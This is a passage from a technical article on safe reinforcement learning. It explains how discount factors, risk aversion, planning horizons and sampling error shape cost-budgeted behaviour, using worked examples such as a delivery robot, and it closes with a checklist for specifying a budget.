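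Savas and colleagues prove that there is always a policy whose cost is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and that this policy can be a fixed rule with some randomness. But in this example, getting closer to the optimum means delivering the package later. A deadline would solve the problem, as would removing the discount from the cost. Without the discount, moving would cost 1 whenever it happened, so any positive cost for waiting would favour moving at once.

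### How the shape of discounting interacts with risk aversion

Exponential discounting reduces weights by the same factor at every step. Hyperbolic discounting uses weights such as 1/(1+t), which fall quickly at first and then slowly. The weight halves from step 0 to step 1 but falls by 9% from step 9 to step 10.

Moghimi and colleagues use a small grid to show how this affects risk-averse agents. The agent chooses one of six targets, and more distant ones take longer to reach. The fourth target has a guaranteed payoff, while each of the other five has two equally likely payoffs.

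| Target | Step at which it pays | Possible payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 40 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 or 70 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 or 40 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 |
| 5 | 9 | 20 or 70 |
| 6 | 11 | 30 or 40 |

With three levels of risk aversion and two kinds of discounting, the agent makes a different choice in each of the six combinations. Risk aversion here is the parameter β of an entropic risk measure for rewards.

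| Agent | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | target 2 | target 1 |
| β = 0.5 | target 3 | target 5 |
| β = 1.5 | target 4 | target 6 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose more distant ones, because the hyperbolic weights fall faster than the exponential ones up to step 3 and more slowly after that.

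The risk-neutral agent chooses between early gambles. Target 2 has an average payoff of 35, which is 1.75 times that of target 1. From target 1 to target 2, the exponential discount weight falls to 64% of its earlier value and the hyperbolic weight to 50%. Waiting for target 2 therefore multiplies the discounted payoff by 1.12 under exponential discounting and by 0.875 under hyperbolic discounting, so only the exponential agent waits.

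For the risk-averse agents, a target's value depends mostly on its lower payoff. At β = 0.5, the first two targets have the same value, 1.39, under both kinds of discounting, because the size of the prize hardly matters when there is an even chance of getting nothing. These agents therefore choose among the later, safer targets, where hyperbolic weights fall more slowly than exponential ones. From target 4 to target 6, the lower payoff rises from 20 to 30. The exponential weight falls to 41% of its earlier value, which more than offsets this increase. The hyperbolic weight falls to two thirds of its earlier value, which exactly offsets the increase, so the chance of getting 40 makes target 6 better.

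Risk aversion doesn't always make a hyperbolic agent wait. Moghimi and colleagues also simulated an investor who could pay for one goal halfway through the period and a more expensive one at the end. When the late goal was twice as valuable, risk-neutral investors with hyperbolic discounting paid for the early goal more often than those with exponential discounting. Strongly risk-averse investors usually secured the early goal under both kinds of discounting. Waiting exposed the investor to market risk, whereas in the grid the distant targets were safer.

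Hyperbolic discounting also makes choices depend on when the agent makes them. With weights of 1/(1+t), $1 now is worth more than $1.10 one step later, but $1 in 365 steps is worth less than $1.10 in 366. An agent that resets t to zero at every step will therefore plan to wait for the $1.10, then take the $1 when it becomes available. Moghimi and colleagues compared such an agent with one that never reset t on 50 Atari games. The second agent did better in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18%, although the researchers trained each agent only three times per game.

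Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, prove that for a class of discount weights that behave like exponential ones in the long run, the best policy eventually settles on a fixed rule. The class excludes hyperbolic weights. They also give an example in which the best policy never settles, because every sixth step has double weight. The agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step loop that pays 3 and a four-step loop that pays 4. At γ = 0.7, its best plan is to alternate forever between the long and short loops, so that it always collects the larger payment on a double-weight step.

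### Spending what is left at the end

Even an undiscounted budget over a fixed number of steps can concentrate risk at the end. The agent can save its budget for a better opportunity, but any budget left after the last step is useless.

Suppose each of the robot's 20 steps has a 10% chance of an urgent order, for which a fast step adds 3 to the reward instead of 1. The budget is still 4, with no discounting. The best policy is to drive fast for urgent orders and otherwise save the budget until the number of steps left equals the number of fast steps the budget still allows, then drive fast to the end. Under this policy, the robot drives fast at the first step in 10% of rounds and at the last step in 88.5%.

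This is reasonable if harm is equally bad at every step, but it is a problem if the last steps are near a customer's door or if a whole fleet finishes at the same time. The designer could then set a separate limit for the last steps or let the robot carry unused budget over to the next round.

### A window that keeps moving forward

Many controllers plan only a short distance ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again, which can change how a discount factor affects behaviour. As in the earlier ten-step round, a robot that gives every new plan a fresh budget of 4 can drive fast all the time, and it will if it discounts only reward. If it plans 20 steps ahead and discounts only cost, every plan starts with a slow step and leaves the fast ones for later, so the robot never drives fast.

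To limit cost over a moving window, the robot also has to count the steps it has already taken. Under a limit of 4 fast steps in any 20 consecutive steps, the robot that discounts reward but not cost can drive fast for 4 steps, slowly for 16, and then repeat.

The window must also be long enough to reveal danger while the agent can still avoid it. The car from the previous section needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the wall, a planner that looks one second ahead predicts no collision and may keep going, but a second later the car is too close to stop in time. The planner has to look at least four seconds ahead or require every plan to end with the car stopped safely.

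In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright over the next H steps. A filter used the prediction to correct risky actions. They trained the system on flat ground and tested several values of H with stronger pushes, on both flat and uneven ground. A longer horizon generally gave earlier warning of a fall, but with 50 steps the filter intervened too often and performance tended to get worse, especially with frequent pushes on uneven ground. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second.

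Ju and colleagues attribute this to noisier training data and a network that fits its training conditions too closely. A fall 40 steps after a state may have little to do with that state, because the robot could have recovered in between. Their training method therefore gives less weight to examples in which the fall comes later. This is also a form of discounting, but the weight reflects how reliable the example is rather than how much the fall matters.

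### Why longer horizons make learning harder

The effect of a single action is easier to see in a short sum than in a long one, because every later step adds its own random costs. Suppose each later step has an independent 5% chance of a cost of 1. The variance of the discounted total is then

> 0.05 × 0.95 / (1−γ²)

If each step independently has a 5% chance of incurring a cost of 1, the variance of the discounted total cost is 2.4 at γ = 0.99 and 23.8 at γ = 0.999. The agent therefore needs about ten times as many runs at the higher discount factor to estimate the average equally precisely. However, the higher discount factor gives a cost 300 steps after an action a weight of 74% instead of 5%. If an action's harm always appears within 20 steps, the extra runs bring very little benefit.

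This may explain a result in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On CartPole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole, discount factors of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 made no significant difference to the final return or the number of safety violations, with ten training runs for each. These discount factors give effective horizons of 50, 100 and 200 steps. An unbalanced pole falls quickly, so all three horizons are probably long enough to include the fall. The result provides little evidence about tasks with delayed harm, and the experiment did not compare discounted with undiscounted cost budgets.

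Training can sometimes use short runs even when the budget covers a long episode. Lim and Yoo run thousands of simulated robots at once for only a few steps between policy updates. If all the robots started at the same point in the episode, each batch of data would cover only a small part of it, so Lim and Yoo start groups of robots at different points. For a 1,000-step episode and runs of 20 steps, 50 groups cover the whole episode, and adding up the groups' average costs gives an estimate of the full cost.

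This estimate needs a safety margin. Suppose each step has an independent 2.5% chance of a cost of 1, which gives an expected total of 25. With 4,096 robots, Lim and Yoo's formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 3.6 at 95% confidence, so the estimated cost must stay below 21.4 to meet a limit of 25. With 512 robots the margin is 21, which leaves a usable budget of only 4. The estimate needs a further margin because earlier versions of the policy influenced the states in which the short runs begin.

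### What to state alongside a budget

"Budget 4, discount factor 0.9" could describe a robot that takes four fast steps at the start of its round or one that takes 13 at the end. A designer should therefore also state:

- the discount factors for reward and cost, and whether each describes the task or only helps training;
- how many steps the budget covers, how long a step lasts and when the count starts;
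- whether the limit applies to the average, the worst runs or every run;
- what happens to unspent budget, and how a new plan accounts for the steps already taken;
- how far ahead the agent looks, and how long after an action its harm can appear.

For the delivery robot, this could read: "The expected undiscounted cost is at most 4 per round of 20 one-second steps, counted from the depot. Unspent budget expires at the end of the round. Each new plan deducts the expected cost of the steps already taken. Planning covers the rest of the round, and any harm from a fast step appears within two seconds. The reward has a discount factor of 0.99, for training only."
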